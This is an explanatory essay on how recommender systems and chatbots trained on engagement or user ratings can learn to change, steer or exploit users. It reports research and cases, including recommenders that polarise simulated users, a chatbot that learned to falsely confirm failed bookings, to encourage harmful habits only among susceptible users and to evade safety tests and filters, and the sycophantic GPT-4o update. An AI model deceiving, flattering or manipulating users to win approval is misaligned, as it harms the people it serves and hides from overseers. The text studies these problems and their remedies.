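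Agents could make this kind of search easier. Human shoppers differ, whereas millions of people might use the same model, so a trick that works on one agent will probably work on many. An update can also change a model's biases. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Such a change would disrupt sellers who had adapted to the old version, but they could soon repeat their tests.

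## How optimising over many interactions can reward changing the user

The methods described so far mostly look for the offer that works best on people as they are. A system that optimises over weeks or months can also gain by changing people.

Suppose a video service recommends one programme a day to someone who watches 60% of the documentaries it suggests but only 40% of the reality shows. After five days of being recommended only reality shows, this person comes to like them more and watches 80%. A system that picks the programme most likely to be watched that day recommends a documentary every day and gets about 18 views in 30 days. A system that recommends only reality shows gets 2 views in the first five days and 20 in the other 25, for a total of 22. The reality shows get more views in total only over periods longer than ten days.

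Reinforcement learning methods search for the policy with the highest total reward over a series of steps. With enough data and a horizon of 30 days, they would learn to recommend the reality shows, because the views gained later would outnumber those lost at the start. They would need only records of what followed different sequences of recommendations, not a concept of taste.

Users can also become more profitable by forming a habit of opening the app, or by becoming more predictable. A system can predict someone's choice between two genres only half the time if they toss a coin, but every time if they always choose the same one. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, discuss addiction and changed beliefs as possible side effects of software whose reward depends on what its users do.

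In *Unknowable Manipulators*, Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017) imagine an algorithm that sells energy drinks on a social network. It might start by advertising to tired students before their exams. Over a longer horizon, it might learn that showing people content that keeps them awake increases sales. They argue that a network's algorithm could develop strategies like this without its operator intending it.

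### Tracing the incentive

A causal influence diagram shows a system's decisions, the reward it maximises and the other things that matter, with arrows from causes to effects. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues use one to describe a recommender that repeatedly chooses posts for a user. Suppose it chooses once a day. The posts and the user's state, such as their mood, habits and opinions, determine today's engagement. Today's posts also affect the user's state tomorrow, which affects tomorrow's engagement.

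The system has an incentive to influence the user if a causal path runs from its action, through the user's state, to a reward that it maximises. When only today's engagement counts, there is no such path, because the change that today's posts make to the user's state doesn't affect engagement until tomorrow. When total engagement counts, the path runs from today's posts to tomorrow's state to tomorrow's engagement. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) suggests imagining that the system could choose its effect on the user's state separately from its other effects, and asking whether that choice would matter to its reward.

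A path makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee one. If the viewer in the example never came to like reality shows, the path would still exist, but recommending them would gain nothing.

The user's state belongs in the diagram even if the company has no record of it. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. Their logs are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Opinions therefore affect future rewards, and a system can get more reward by changing them even if it doesn't represent them explicitly.

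Kasirzadeh and Evans use "user tampering" to mean influencing users' opinions in order to increase long-term engagement. They call it learnable if the system can raise its reward this way, whether or not it ever does. Showing that a system has learned it requires finding a situation where the system recommends something it would not have recommended if it had been trained the same way in a world where recommendations didn't affect people's preferences. This test is demanding because nobody can observe that world directly, although a simulation can come much closer.

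### Simulated users who change

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a news recommender that offers each user 30 articles in sequence, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. In the simulation, seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more partisan, so they click on more of their own side's articles later. This is a simplified version of an effect researchers have reported on social media.

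The system learned a strategy with three phases. In the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed what kind of users they were. In the second quarter, it mainly recommended right-wing articles, although these users clicked on few of them. By the second half, they had become more left-wing, and the system showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, the kind of articles they already liked. The strategy also appeared with types of user that were not in the training data.

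The polarising strategy earned only slightly more reward than a simple rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept settling on the polarising strategy when a safer one did almost as well. The result also suggests that a company could avoid polarisation without losing much. Both points depend on how strongly users react, which the researchers chose.

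*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation of users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect to be offered. Users with certain tastes choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximises immediate engagement, with one that uses reinforcement learning. They also trained versions that were penalised for changes in users' tastes.

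The penalised objective has three equally weighted parts: engagement, how much the user would have valued the same items with their initial tastes, and how much they would have valued them with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
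| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by moving nearly everyone's tastes to the same place. The items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. A company that tracked only engagement would conclude that this recommender was the best of the four. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far, so a system can change people even when it has no incentive to.

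Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a system trained by reinforcement learning would learn to change users because doing so was rewarded, and that real settings may differ. Their simulations show that ordinary training methods can produce strategies that change users, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Short-sighted systems inside a longer loop

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that the way a company tunes its recommender can bring back the long-term incentive to change users, even if the recommender maximises only immediate clicks.

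One experiment used a simple game in which a learner repeatedly chooses whether to "cooperate" with its future self. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and adds a full point to the next round. A learner that maximises only its score in the current round should never cooperate, and learners trained in the ordinary way almost never did.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, which trains a group of learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. When the group was large, the learners often cooperated. Each was still trained only on immediate reward, but those that happened to invest in later rounds tended to score higher when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them.

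An outer loop isn't always needed. Q-learning, a common method, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three out of five runs, even though it gave no weight to the future. A learner that usually repeats its last move mostly cooperates right after it has already cooperated, when scores are higher, so it overestimates the value of cooperating.

The researchers also simulated a news site where showing people an article increases their interest in its topic, and people come back more often if they like what they see. The systems were trained to predict clicks accurately. Adding the outer loop improved their predictions but also made users' interests change faster and further. Among equally accurate systems, those with the outer loop had changed their users more when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below, so weak learners apparently couldn't respond to the incentive to change users.

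Companies also run an outer loop, in which they retrain their models, adjust the settings and keep the versions that do best in A/B tests. If they judge those versions by retention or revenue over several months, this loop may favour versions that change users, even though each model predicts only the next click.

### Steering real people

Simulated users behave as their designers specify, so experiments with real people are an important check. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained software to steer people's choices in three tasks. They first fitted a neural network to records of people's behaviour in an ordinary version of each task. They then used reinforcement learning to train an "adversary" against this network, and tested the adversary on volunteers recruited online.

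In one task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares, and sometimes won a cent. The adversary tried to make them prefer one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 wins to each over the 100 rounds. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time. The artificial person, which the researchers had fitted to data from 484 people, chose it 76% of the time.

The adversary did this by controlling when people saw the wins. It first rewarded the target square until they settled on it. It then assigned wins to the other square in rounds when they were unlikely to choose it, so most of those wins went unseen. If people tended to switch back after trying the other square and winning nothing, it put a win on that square just after they left.

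Another task tested self-control. Participants had to press a key when they saw one shape and do nothing when they saw another, which appeared in 10% of the 350 rounds. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and had no data on how participants were doing. The 139 participants whose shapes it ordered made 11.7 errors on average, 23% more than the average of 9.5 among 770 people who saw the shapes in random order. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people made more mistakes, but kept them spread out enough that people didn't become alert.

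The last task was an investment game. In each of ten rounds, the participant received 20 units and could send any of them to a trustee, played by the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. One version of the adversary was trained on data from 232 people to earn as much as possible. It returned a lot in the early rounds to build trust, then less and less, and nothing in the last round. With 209 participants, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Another version, trained to make both sides earn the same, significantly reduced the gap between them in a test with 155 people, so the same method can also help people cooperate.

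These experiments show that records of ordinary behaviour can be enough to work out how to steer people, even if nobody identifies a bias in advance. The tactics were also specific to people. When the researchers tried the squares-task adversary on a simple learning algorithm, the algorithm chose the target only 55% of the time.

But Dezfouli and colleagues told the adversary to steer people, so the experiments don't show that a system would learn to do this while pursuing some other goal. The participants also weren't clearly making mistakes. In the squares task, they preferred the square that had paid them more often, which is sensible when the payments don't depend on what one is likely to do next. The tasks were short, with a basic payment of 40 cents, and participants had little chance to compare experiences or switch to an alternative. The researchers steered choices within a session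 and didn't test for lasting changes in preferences. In the self-control task, they also excluded people who made 32 or more errors, so the result may not apply to the least attentive.

### What real platforms show

It is harder to tell whether commercial recommenders have learned to change their users. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues wrote that YouTube, Meta and other companies seemed to be considering a switch to long-term objectives and more powerful reinforcement learning. But X's feed code, described earlier, is closer to picking the best next item.

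There is some evidence that platforms change users in ways that affect their later engagement. After researchers paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, those people used it much less, as one would expect if their earlier use was partly a habit. But many products are habit-forming, so this doesn't show that Facebook's ranking had learned to strengthen the habit. Carroll and colleagues also point out that companies have had to demote angry posts and clickbait, which suggests that recommenders had learned to promote them. But such posts attract engagement immediately, so recommenders could have learned this without optimising for later engagement.

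Some evidence also points against large effects. The long experiment on Facebook and Instagram mentioned earlier found that the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on how users felt about the other political party. This result covers one opinion on two platforms, and a recommender could still affect habits or tastes. Outside researchers can rarely check this, because they would need access to the models. Twitter, for example, left out the trained weights when it published parts of its algorithm.

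### Changed compared with what?

The viewer who came to enjoy reality shows could just as well have come to enjoy jazz. The system would still have gained by changing the viewer's tastes, but many people would be grateful for that change. A maths tutor has to change its students to be useful.

The definition of a mistake used so far works badly when the system changes what the person would choose after careful thought. The outcome may not be a mistake when judged by what they would choose now, even if they would once have found it horrifying.

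In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first one he sees at -100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. A system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step therefore does better by converting him whenever there are at least three steps. Most people would object to this, but the objection mostly disappears if we replace the conspiracy theories with exercise classes, which Bob hates until he gets fit. The ratings are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which changes are good.

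One response is to judge everything by the person's initial preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, however, the system should then pull him back whenever he starts to have doubts. This approach can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that maximised his initial preferences would push him into that life and keep him there. Judging by the person's final preferences is worse, because the system can then influence the preferences used to judge it.

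Another response is to compare the person with how they would have developed without the system. But "without the system" could mean with random recommendations, posts in date order, a competitor's app or no app at all. This problem arose in the Facebook experiments, where participants spent the time they had freed on other apps. People can also become more extreme or more unhappy without a recommender, so how they would have developed without one isn't always a good standard.

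Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. The most cautious objective allows a system to influence someone only if every version of that person it could produce would be at least as satisfied as with no system. In Bob's case, this means the system can do nothing. The researchers point out that people still help each other acceptably without a theory of which changes count as improvements.

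A more practical option, suggested in the 2023 paper on manipulation, is to ask users how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and to ask them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. If both answers are favourable, there is much less reason to object. But a platform that earns money from people's time may not want to act on the first answer and may have influenced the second.

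### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to shorten the horizon. A system that maximises only the next few days of viewing would stick with documentaries in the example, because the reality shows take more than ten days to produce more total viewing. More generally, Carroll and colleagues consider users who have two possible sets of preferences and can't change back. They prove that if the system's average reward is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, changing the user is always optimal over a long enough horizon.

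But short horizons encourage clickbait, which gets a click today and reduces trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. Similarly, a platform that gave more weight to the future had more reason to avoid glossy products. A longer horizon gives the system more incentive to avoid disappointing people, but also more time to change them so that they aren't disappointed. Which effect matters more depends on the product. A short horizon also gives up legitimate long-term benefits, such as helping someone learn a language, and an outer loop may undo the short horizon anyway.

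Penalising changes in taste avoids some of these problems. In the 2022 simulation, the penalised long-horizon recommender did much better when judged by users' initial tastes. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight. It was 8% compared with the short-sighted recommender, but 30% compared with the same recommender without the penalty, which would matter to a company that sells advertising.

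A penalty also requires the company to predict how people's tastes would develop under recommendations it hasn't tried. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to predict this from 7,500 simulated histories of slates and choices. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the score of the harmful one, which was unpenalised and trained on simulated users. It estimated a total of 7.17 on the three measures, when the true score was 3.36. Real people are more complicated and would probably be harder to predict. The penalty also discourages good changes, because it applies to any departure from the chosen baseline.

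A company can train the system as if influence had no effect, instead of penalising influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose this for "delicate" states, such as political beliefs, which are easy to manipulate and for which it is hard to say what would be good. The system gets credit only for effects on its reward that don't pass through the delicate state.

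For the video service, this would mean calculating the reward from each recommendation as if the viewer's tastes had developed under some default recommendation. If the default is a documentary, the calculation keeps the viewer's chance of watching a reality show at 40%, however many reality shows they have actually seen. The system therefore gains nothing by changing their tastes and recommends documentaries.

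This requires a causal model, because experiments on users generally can't isolate these effects over more than one step. Someone also has to choose the default, which raises the baseline problem again. The method removes the system's incentive to influence people, but the system may still change their beliefs as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend it only for states that are hard to damage by accident. They suggest that political beliefs may be hard to damage in this way, since most people hear from many sides and can think for themselves.

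Hiding the incentive can also make a recommender slow to respond to changes in a user's tastes that it did not cause. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics on their own. A system that works from an old model of this user's tastes would keep showing them hardly any political articles, even though they now click on most of the ones they see.

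## How systems come to single out the most susceptible users

A system that can tell its users apart may get a higher average score by treating most of them well and exploiting only the few who are susceptible than by misleading everyone.

Suppose 1,000 people each tell a chatbot about a plan that would harm them, such as spending their savings on lottery tickets, and then rate its reply with a thumbs up or down. Of these people, 980 give a thumbs up to honest advice 80% of the time and to encouragement 30% of the time. The other 20 want encouragement, and they give a thumbs up to honest advice 40% of the time and to encouragement 95% of the time.

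| Policy | Thumbs up from the 980 | Thumbs up from the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 784 | 8 | 792 |
| Encourages everyone | 294 | 19 | 313 |
| Encourages only the 20 | 784 | 19 | 803 |

The chatbot that encourages only the 20 does best, with an approval rate of 80.3%, compared with 79.2% for the one that is honest with everyone. A manager who saw only these two figures would think the first chatbot was slightly better. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations from it would have a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong.

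The chatbot can only do this if its data shows who the 20 are. If it had to treat everyone alike, honesty would be the better policy by a wide margin, and encouragement would be better only if nearly half of all users were susceptible. Personalisation therefore creates the incentive in this example.

The incentive is also easier to find among susceptible users. Across all users, an A/B test would need about 21,000 ratings of each version to reliably detect an improvement of 1.1 percentage points. Among susceptible users, the two rates are 40% and 95%, so about a dozen ratings of each kind of reply would usually reveal the difference.

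### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot would learn to single out susceptible users. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained language model from Meta, and trained it further with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each reply, so it can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, whereas the usual methods need someone to compare two replies to the same message.

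In each round of training, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies as those users would. The researchers labelled the replies in the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good and those in the worst-rated sixteenth as bad. KTO then made the chatbot more likely to write replies like the good ones and less likely to write ones like the bad. Training continued until the ratings stopped rising. Nobody suggested any tactics to the chatbot, so it could find new ones only through random variation in its replies.

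At first, all the simulated users gave "gameable" feedback, meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. The chatbot had behaved well in most scenarios before this training, but within a few rounds it learned harmful behaviour in all four settings.

In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as drinking, gambling or violence, said they wanted to give in to it, and approved of replies that supported doing so. The chatbot learned to encourage them and gave advice on how to do it.

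In the booking setting, users asked the chatbot to make a purchase, such as a plane ticket, but the booking tool always returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it kept asking for details as if there had been no error, or tried to discourage the user from travelling, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

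In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic.

The chatbot's behaviour was simplest in the political setting. It inferred users' opinions from their questions and learned to agree strongly, however extreme those opinions were. It already tended to agree with users before the training.

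The false booking confirmations exploit users' ignorance rather than a bias. The therapy setting comes closer to exploiting a bias, because users there can see the whole reply and approve of something they would probably reject after careful thought.

### When only 2% of users are susceptible

The assumption that everyone rewards bad advice is least realistic in therapy, where many people would rather hear a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of gameable and non-gameable users. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user's history, habits of thought and character traits. The profiles of gameable users implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, while the other profiles implied that the users were independent.

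Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It responded differently to two people whose profiles differed only in their character traits. The result also held when the profiles didn't describe the gameable users as gullible, which means the chatbot could learn from less obvious cues.

The researchers also asked a version trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, it nearly always presented its harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the profile, and it often proposed to manipulate or deceive users for their supposed benefit. It rarely gave an openly harmful motive. But a language model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it arrives at an answer, so this reasoning can't establish why the chatbot behaved as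 it did.

### Why tests and filters missed it

Standard safety tests can miss such a chatbot. Williams and colleagues ran public tests of toxicity and of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Many of the harmful chatbots scored about the same as the original model, even when all the users in training had been gameable. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ at all. This would be expected if the harmful behaviour appears only in response to certain cues, which a general test is unlikely to contain.

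Using another language model to judge the chatbot's conversations worked better in the therapy and political settings, where the harm was obvious, than in the booking and advice settings, where it was subtler. This check also requires conversations like those in the training data, so outsiders usually can't run it.

The researchers then tried to prevent the problem, first by mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a company relying on them would have become more confident in a chatbot that was still harmful.

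Filtering the training data helped more. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, removed conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot was trained on them. The researchers tried several versions of the filter, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do, but none was clearly the best.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking. This is harder to detect, because a traveller who was lied to will eventually find that they have no ticket, while one who was persuaded to stay at home may never suspect anything. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones the filter missed.

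### Does it matter that the users were simulated?

The main objection to these experiments is that no real person took part. A language model played the users, and the researchers' prompts largely determined what those users would reward. If real people don't reward harmful replies, or do so only in ways that a chatbot can't predict, the results are weak evidence about commercial chatbots.

Williams and colleagues reply that experiments with real users would have been expensive and, in settings like drug abuse, ethically questionable. They also argue that their results don't require simulated users to resemble people in general, because a small minority of gameable users is enough. They think it plausible that such a minority exists. People like to hear that they are right, and they usually rate a reply before they have seen its consequences.

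Williams and colleagues also cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, which did involve real people. It found that training on human ratings can make language models better at convincing raters that wrong answers are correct. The model had no information about individual raters, so it could learn only tricks that worked on raters in general. Williams and colleagues expect users' feedback to be easier to game, because a chatbot has some information about the user it is talking to.

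This is a good reply to the claim that nobody would reward harmful advice, but a weaker one to the claim that a real system couldn't identify the people who do. In the experiments, every user came with a clear profile and every reply was rated. Many real users never rate replies, and their susceptibility may be hard to infer from what they write. However, a 2% minority of a chatbot's 100 million users would be two million people, and the system may have months of conversations with each of them.

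The results also come from small models. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, but today's leading models are far more capable. They may be better at detecting both harmful advice and the users who want it. We can't tell from these experiments which would matter more.

### The GPT-4o update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that was trained with a larger role for users' ratings. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more flattering, and it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

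OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

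A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 6 on users' approval, and a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for a quarter of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.5 to 6.75. If it counts for half, the flattering reply wins by 7.5 to 7, even though nobody decided to reward flattery.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data, and OpenAI thought these changes might have contributed. We therefore don't know how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

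OpenAI's checks failed in much the same way as the tests in the simulations. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

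In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but it may also reward systems for changing what satisfies people.

The case supports the view that optimising for approval can make a chatbot worse for its users without anyone intending it. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy, and the company withdrew the update within days although users in the A/B test had liked it. This account is OpenAI's own, and the company has an obvious reason to describe the episode as an accident. But it can't say that nobody had thought of the risk, because staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

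There is no sign that the update singled out susceptible people. The flattery seems to have been widespread, which probably helps explain why OpenAI noticed it over a single weekend. If the model had encouraged impulsive decisions only among the 2% of users who most welcomed it, the company might have taken much longer to find out. In its account, OpenAI does not say how many people the update harmed or who they were.

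### Models that compete for sales and votes

A language model that writes for a whole audience may learn to mislead it even without information about individuals. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models acting as sellers, election candidates and social media users to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In the elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour. These changes appeared even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

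A 188.6% increase means almost three times as much disinformation as before, which could still be a small amount if there was little to begin with. The audiences were also simulated, so the results depend on how closely those audiences resemble real buyers and voters. As with the false booking confirmations, some of the deception may exploit ignorance rather than a bias.

### Gambling and the "high-value" customer

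Gambling companies have a stronger financial reason than chatbot developers to single out susceptible people, because customers who can't stop betting may lose far more than the rest. Suppose a bookmaker has 1,000 customers and can send any of them a free bet that costs it £5. The offer leads 980 of them to lose an average of £4 extra, and the other 20, who have lost control of their gambling, to lose an extra £200 each. If the bookmaker sends the offer to everyone, it spends £5,000 to gain £7,920, a profit of £2,920. If it sends the offer only to the 20, it makes a profit of £3,900.

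Software that predicts how customers respond to offers could pick out the 20 from their betting records, along with any rich customer who simply enjoys betting.

In a long-running English court case, a former problem gambler, whom the courts call RTM, sued the online bookmaker Sky Betting and Gaming over its marketing to him between 2017 and 2019. He argued that the company had used his data unlawfully to send him personalised offers, and that these led him to gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have.

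Sky Betting kept around 500 constantly updated data points on each customer it tracked, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court*. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* describes some of the models the company built from such data. One predicted whether people who bet on sport outside matches would also bet during them. Another flagged customers whose activity on a particular game was abnormally high, so that the company could improve its offers to them.

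RTM received an average of two marketing emails a day. In August 2018, the company selected him for 114 email campaigns, according to passages from the trial judgment quoted by Bailiwick Express. The company had used modelling to classify him as a "high value" customer, but never as at high enough risk for it to stop marketing to him. The financial thresholds for stopping were so high that he could not have reached them on his modest means, even when he was spending all the money he could get.

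Fixed thresholds of this kind protect rich customers better than poor ones, because a loss that is trivial to one person may ruin another. Sky Betting's witnesses accepted that some of the customers most attractive to its marketing team might also be those most at risk of harm. The company eventually suspended RTM's account for safer-gambling reasons in late 2018 or early 2019, according to the AI Incident Database (2026).

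### What the courts found about knowledge

In January 2025 the High Court ruled in RTM's favour. According to *Gambling with Consent* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025), the judge found that he had clicked the consent buttons without thinking about what they meant, and that his gambling problem had made his choices less than fully free. She concluded that he had not validly consented to the marketing, and left compensation for a later hearing. She also accepted that he had wanted the marketing and perhaps even craved it, and the emails would count as a success if we took his clicks as showing what he wanted.

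In *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), three Court of Appeal judges unanimously overturned the High Court's ruling against Sky Betting. They held that consent depends on what a person does, what the company has told them and the general relationship between the two, not on the person's state of mind. Otherwise, they reasoned, no company could be sure it had consent, because any customer might have an addiction that the company had no way of knowing about. They also noted evidence that Sky Betting built its customer profiles mainly from people's transactions, not from cookies. A ban on tracking cookies would therefore have done little to stop this kind of profiling.

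Neither court found that Sky Betting knew RTM was addicted, and the Court of Appeal noted that the trial judge had not found that the company even had grounds to know. This is not a finding that it was unaware, because the trial had focused on consent. In a separate case about advertising cookies in early 2023, the data protection regulator found no evidence that the company had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers, according to Computer Weekly. That is some evidence about the company's aims, but it concerns a later period.

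The company's knowledge may still affect the outcome. The Court of Appeal held that this knowledge was irrelevant to consent, but said it could be relevant to whether the company had used the data fairly. It sent the case back to the High Court, where RTM's claims of unfairness remain undecided. According to Mondaq's *UK Data Protection Consent*, the regulator takes a similar view of fairness in its updated guidance. The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) records that RTM won permission in September 2026 to appeal further on part of his case, so the Court of Appeal's decision may not be final.

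The case fits the pattern in the bookmaker example, but it is one man's case and no court has calculated how much the marketing cost him. It also involved more planning than the chatbot experiments. Sky Betting's staff built models to find customers who would respond to offers, and somebody set the thresholds meant to protect them. They may not have wanted to reach addicts, but they could have foreseen that some of the most responsive customers would be people who couldn't stop. A company can know that it has such customers without knowing which ones they are, and a model that ranks people only by likely spending won't distinguish them from the rest.

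## Whether manipulation requires an intention to manipulate

Sky Betting's staff at least chose to build models that found responsive customers. Nobody made a comparable choice in the simulated therapy experiments, where a chatbot learned to encourage drinking because simulated users rated those replies highly. Many people would still call the chatbot manipulative. Others would say that manipulation, like lying, has to be intentional.

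The argument that nobody has to mean it has three premises:

1. A policy influences people by way of their biases.
2. It does so systematically, because this raises the objective.
3. Influence of this sort is manipulation.

If all three are true, manipulation can happen without any person intending it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the philosopher Robert Noggle imagines an algorithm that tries different content, screen designs and notifications, and keeps whatever gets more people to buy a product or vote for a candidate. Noggle thinks the algorithm could well end up with features we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

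### Influence through a bias

Some policies clearly work through biases. When StubHub hid its fees, many buyers spent more than they would have if they had seen the full price upfront. But people also respond without much reasoning to influences that few would call manipulative. Noggle mentions graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking, which may tell smokers nothing new, and dressing up for a job interview, which reveals little about how someone usually is. A surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive an operation will probably persuade more people than one who says that 10% die, and the surgeon has to start with one figure or the other.

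Choosing a figure for its effect isn't necessarily harmless. Noggle compares the situation to a crowded train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. Jones, who is on the way to a job interview, uses the crowding to push a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Jones can't excuse the push by pointing out that some bumping was inevitable. But the example also gives some support to the view that intention matters. If the train had lurched and Jones had knocked the rival out by accident, the rival would have been just as late, but nobody would accuse Jones of a dirty trick.

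### Why the policy is there

*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes someone who sets off in Daniel a sudden, strong desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. This person bypasses Daniel's reasoning but doesn't manipulate him. Anyone who defines manipulation without mentioning intention has to explain why this case doesn't count.

The premise that the influence exists because it raises the objective explains Daniel's case, since nobody put that person in his way because of the effect it would have. It would be different if a drinks app kept showing Daniel reminders of the relationship because he ordered more when it did. The premise also deals with a problem that Carroll and colleagues raise. While a system is trying out actions at random, it might do something covert and harmful that happens to earn a reward. They think a definition that counted this as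 manipulation would be too broad, because the system doesn't do it consistently.

One could object that software selects for sales, not for mistakes. Suppose a travel site's software generates and tests 40 versions of the checkout page. (Google once tested 41 shades of blue for its links, as Burr and colleagues recall.) The site takes 100,000 bookings a month. On the old page, 20% of customers added luggage insurance at $15, and on the winning page 24% do. The new page brings in another 4,000 sales and $60,000 a month, though nobody knows why more customers buy the insurance.

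An analyst later suspects that the new layout makes the insurance look compulsory, and tests a version that adds the word "optional". Only 20.5% of customers buy insurance when shown this version. The misunderstanding therefore seems to account for about 3,500 of the 4,000 extra sales.

The philosopher Elliott Sober describes a toy sieve that lets only small balls through, and all the small balls happen to be green. The sieve selects balls for being small, not for being green, since painting them red would make no difference. On the travel site, by contrast, correcting the mistake removes most of the extra sales. So the software kept the page because of the mistake, even though its data contained no record of it.

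This test also shows when the premise is false. If sales had stayed at 24%, the new page might simply have reminded people of something they wanted.

### Accounts that require an intention

Philosophers disagree most about the remaining premise, that influence of this sort is manipulation. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions, which usually works by exploiting that person's weaknesses. They add that someone must intend the influence to be hidden. People know that many causes of their behaviour lie outside their awareness, and can live with that, but they don't expect someone to meddle with their decisions on purpose.

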